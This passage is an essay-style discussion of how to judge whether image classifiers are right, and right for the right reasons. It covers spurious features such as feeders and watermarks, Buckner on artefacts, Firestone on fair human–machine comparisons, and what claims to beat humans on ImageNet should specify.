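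Many researchers ask instead whether a feature is relevant to the task, but according to Bell and Wang they rarely define "relevant". Their example is a photograph of an angler holding a tench. ImageNet has a class for scuba divers but none for anglers, so only the fish counts as relevant. If someone added an "angler" class, the fingers around the fish would become good evidence for it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), lists texture, backgrounds and secondary objects among the non-essential features. Treating texture as non-essential is reasonable for cars but not for terriers, whose coats help distinguish the breeds.

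The fourth standard does not depend on human habits. A feature z is stable across a set of circumstances if

P(class | z) is the same in all of them.

This explains what is wrong with recognising cows by grass, and it allows a classifier to use signs that people overlook. But Bell and Wang note that no correlation survives every conceivable change, so someone has to decide which changes in circumstances matter. For example, a test on "natural" new photographs could use pictures from another city or another continent, and a feature might pass with one set of pictures and fail with the other.

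Whether a correlation is causal doesn't settle the choice. On a common view, a correlation is causal if changing one thing changes the other. The feeder passes that test because hanging one in a garden attracts hummingbirds, but the terrier's coat fails it because clipping the coat does not change the breed. Yet the coat is better evidence of the breed than the feeder is of a hummingbird, because the breed produces the coat wherever the dog goes, while the feeder only makes hummingbirds more likely, by an amount that depends on the garden. A correlation can also be stable without either thing causing the other. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness helps to predict the tides even though it does not cause them.

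### Judging by the job

The fifth standard counts what mistakes cost:

cost in use = average of C(answer, truth) over the pictures that the job involves.

Ordinary top-1 error is the special case in which the pictures are ImageNet's, the truth is the official label, and every mistake has a penalty of 1. A hospital that treats snakebites would choose different penalties. It would set a small penalty for confusing two species that need the same antivenom and a large one for mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one, because that mistake could kill a patient.

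Under this standard, correctness depends on what the classifier is for. The standard suits ImageNet poorly because the dataset was not made for any one job, so a classifier can be correct for one user and wrong for another. A good score can also mislead even when the data come from the right job. Bell and Wang describe a study by Zech and colleagues of networks used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. One network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Both the token's position and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals.

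Invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose a test has 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 2% do. A program looks only at the token and gives every patient from A the higher risk. Of the 320 patients with pneumonia, 300 (93.75%) are at A, and of the 1,680 without it, 980 (58.3%) are at B. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without, and count ties as half, the chance that the program ranks them correctly is

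0.9375 × 0.583 + ½ × (0.9375 × 0.417 + 0.0625 × 0.583) ≈ 0.76.

The figure within either hospital is 0.5, the same as guessing. The program would be useless to a doctor at A or B, even though it scores well on their combined data.

### Five cases

The table applies the standards to five answers. Each picture shows the animal or object named in the answer and has the right official label, so the answer is correct by the first two standards. The entries for the other three standards are judgements, not measurements.

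| Basis of the answer | Do people use it? | Does it hold when circumstances change? | Is it good enough for a job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail that separates two snake species | Experts do | Yes, wherever the detail is visible | Yes, if it is reliable enough for the risk |
| A terrier's coat | Breeders probably do, along with other signs | Mostly, but not on clipped dogs or statues | Yes, for ordinary photographs of dogs |
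| A feeder, for "hummingbird" | As a hint when the bird is hard to see | No, since other birds and bees visit feeders | Perhaps for suggesting captions, but not for counting birds |
| A watermark, for "carton" | Not to recognise the object | No, only where such watermarks are common | Perhaps for searching similar web pages, but not for sorting parcels |
| An invisible but stable pattern | No | Yes, within the range where it is stable | Yes, if nobody is likely to tamper with the pictures |

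The standards differ most on the invisible pattern. Someone who wants a classifier to see as people do would reject it, while someone who wants reliable names for ordinary photographs could accept it. Most people don't know to look for the snake detail either, but an expert can point it out, and others can then check it for themselves. With an invisible pattern, people can only check the classifier's answers, for example by comparing them with DNA tests.

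If the official label for the sidewinder from Utah is wrong, a classifier that recognised the snake by its scales would be right by the second standard but wrong by the first.

### A right answer for the right reason

A correct label for one photograph does not show what the classifier based it on. The next table compares three imaginary classifiers: one answers "hummingbird" when it detects the bird, another when it detects the feeder, and the third when it detects either.

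| Picture | Detects the bird | Detects the feeder | Detects either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | right | right | right |
| Hummingbird on a branch | right | wrong | right |
| Bee at a feeder | right | wrong | wrong |

Only the picture of the bee shows that the last classifier's rule is faulty, and such pictures are rare in ImageNet. The networks that called bees on feeders "hummingbird" may have had a similar rule.

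We can call an answer right for the right reason if the classifier would still be right when the surroundings change and the object stays the same, or when the object is replaced and the surroundings stay the same. This definition depends on which changes we include. A classifier that recognises terriers by their coats passes if we change only the garden or the owner, but fails if we also clip the dog's coat.

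### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

People cannot look at an invisible pattern and decide whether it belongs to the object. Ilyas and colleagues found that some non-robust features help networks to classify ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that the debate had considered only whether such features are signal or noise. A pattern that predicts labels on new photographs is more than noise, but it could still be an artefact, by which he means something that the processing adds and that carries information without being a property of the thing itself.

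A lens flare shows where the light is coming from, but the streak was not in the scene. Similarly, an engineer can approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, but the sum overshoots next to the jump, however many waves the engineer adds. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

Buckner allows that a network might detect real properties that people miss, so a pattern invisible to people need not be an artefact. Similarly, many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in feathers that look plain to people. These contrasts are real and may matter to a bird choosing a mate.

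Buckner connects the question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. It has also been "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. If the date is still to come, past observations fit both descriptions, yet people expect emeralds to stay green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner replies that this gives people some reason to trust the patterns they notice, but no reason to think other patterns cannot also predict the future. If a network could predict how proteins fold from patterns that make no sense to people, scientists would lose a lot by ignoring those patterns.

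He proposes three ways to separate artefacts from real patterns:

- Find out what produces the pattern. Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to a setting in the program and could then reduce them.
- Look for the same pattern with very different methods. If it keeps appearing, it is less likely to come from any one of them.
- Change the pattern and see what else changes. Buckner used to get a visual migraine, with a jagged blind spot, whenever he cycled through a certain forest on sunny days. The blind spot predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the forest.

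The watermark on cartons shows a limit of the second method. Networks of quite different designs associate the watermark with cartons, so the association is not a quirk of one network. However, their training pictures came from similar sources and already contained the watermark. It is a real feature of those pictures, but it has nothing to do with what a carton is. Researchers would need to vary the source of the pictures as well as the network to discover that.

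Other work weakens Buckner's starting point. He treats non-robust features as features that people cannot understand, but a feature as visible as a cat's whiskers can also be non-robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argued that non-robust features are much less useful outside the original task. If so, they are probably not general properties of objects.

Buckner himself raises another difficulty. Whether something is an artefact depends on what people want. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so there they were part of the picture. Deciding what counts as an artefact therefore requires deciding what the classifier is for.

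### Fair tests of ability

A wrong answer can also mislead, because a person or machine may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, so they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. Changing the test can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to one, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words but not the grammar.

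Firestone gives three conditions for a fair comparison, which a single study need not meet all at once:

1. Give machines human limitations. Some alterations that fool networks are too small to appear at all on an ordinary 8-bit screen, so people never get to see them. Elsayed and colleagues reduced this difference by making networks view pictures through a model of the eye.
2. Give people the limitations of machines. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call a strange pattern "some vertical bars". Zhou and Firestone gave people labels to choose from, though educated guesses may explain much of the agreement they found.
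3. Adapt the task to each. Ullman and colleagues had found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture but suddenly fail when the patch gets slightly smaller, while networks decline gradually. They had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy also fell suddenly.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, add that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret an experiment. They also distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a task from ones that are merely sufficient, a distinction that also applies to cues such as the feeder.

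Firestone thinks some differences remain after a fair test. In a 2018 study by Kim, Ricci and Serre, nine convolutional networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still failed after a million. Differences in eyesight or in the available answers can't explain that gap. But the result applies only to those networks. Earlier work had suggested that visual reasoning needs feedback connections. Funke and colleagues found that it might not, although Firestone calls their solution inefficient.

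Some of Karpathy's errors on ImageNet came from overlooking a class on the list, which is little evidence about his vision. He also confused similar breeds, mostly because he didn't know enough to tell them apart, and a better interface would not have fixed that.

One of Firestone's examples stretches the idea of competence too far. He cites the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs, which learned to rely on shape, as evidence that such networks could have used shape all along. The experiment shows that a network of this design can learn to use shape, but not that one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs already can. Only the second finding would help explain how an ordinary ImageNet classifier got its score.

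Allowing for every limitation can also make it too easy to find similarities between networks and people. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who find the evidence that networks recognise objects as people do "remarkably weak". They call for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Accurately classifying ordinary photographs is not a severe test of human-like recognition.

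### People take shortcuts too

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) warns against what he calls anthropofabulation, which is assuming that intelligence must look human and then comparing machines with an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. For example, critics say that networks need far more training examples than people do. But Buckner estimates that a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes could get tens of thousands of examples, rather than one, if we count the changing views and the brain's replay of them during sleep.

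He also doubts that the distinction between competence and performance can settle every dispute, because researchers can define a competence in different ways. If one researcher wants a classifier to name breeds and another wants it to recognise dogs in any pose, they could agree on all the results and still disagree about whether the classifier is competent.

People's explanations of their own answers are also unreliable. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants choose an item, and the experimenter secretly gives them a different one. Most readily explain why they chose the substitute. Buckner therefore separates the reasons that caused a decision from the reasons that would justify it. A birdwatcher who says she recognised a hummingbird by its beak may have been influenced by the feeder. To find out, researchers would have to show her pictures with and without the feeder, as they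 do with a network.

Defenders of classifiers can therefore object that people take shortcuts too, so it is unfair to reject a machine's answers because they rest on shortcuts. Buckner's examples come mostly from outside vision. In one, some players of the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few points. He observes that we blame the designers for rewarding the wrong thing rather than conclude that the players misunderstood the game, and he suggests treating networks the same way.

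The objection refutes the argument that a classifier cannot be recognising an object if it uses the surroundings, since people use surroundings too, and often should. But it does not make every shortcut acceptable. The watermark is a poor sign of a carton whether a person or a classifier relies on it. Blaming ImageNet's makers for the watermark may be fair, but it doesn't help a user whose classifier labels a watermarked picture of something else "carton".

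The objection also doesn't establish how much people depend on such cues. Someone may guess "hummingbird" from a blurred shape near a feeder but change their mind when they see that it is a bee. The fair response is to hold people and classifiers to the same standard and test both on the same altered pictures. The main ImageNet experiments on image backgrounds did not run that test. Neither examples from video games nor the assumption that people would make no mistakes can replace it. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), a paper on language models, makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Elliott Sober on animal research: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

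### What a claim to beat people should specify

A claim that a classifier is better than people at recognising objects needs four details before anyone can test it.

Anyone claiming that a classifier beats humans on ImageNet should state who decided which answers were right, whether those judges knew which answers came from the model, and how they treated pictures with several valid labels. If reviewers recheck the model's apparent mistakes, they should recheck the humans' too.

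A comparison with humans should describe the people and their training, including how many took part, how well they knew the classes, how long they had, and whether they could consult examples. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends designing such studies around the differences between people and algorithms. Algorithms don't get tired, for instance, so researchers should let people take breaks or report that no breaks were given. For dog breeds, the best comparison would include a dog show judge, because beating someone who has just learned the breeds is a much weaker result.

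The range of images matters because an average score depends on the mix of images tested. ViT-3B's lead over the best labeller in 2022, for example, depended on ImageNet's large share of organisms. Separate scores for animals and objects would reveal this dependence, which a claim about "images" in general obscures.

A claim that a classifier beats humans should list the changes under which its lead is supposed to hold, such as photographs from other sources, unusual backgrounds, or deliberate tampering. Both the classifier and the humans have to take the test under those changes. Someone sorting new holiday photographs may not need protection against tampering, but someone identifying venomous snakes needs to know whether the classifier still works when the snake is in a hospital bucket instead of on desert sand.

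In the 2022 comparison, Greedy Soups gave an acceptable label slightly more often than the best of five trained people on 1,000 of ImageNet's validation images. Its lead came from images of organisms. To support a broader claim, such as that the model is better at recognising animals wherever they appear, researchers would have to test it and the same people on photos of animals in settings where ImageNet rarely shows them.
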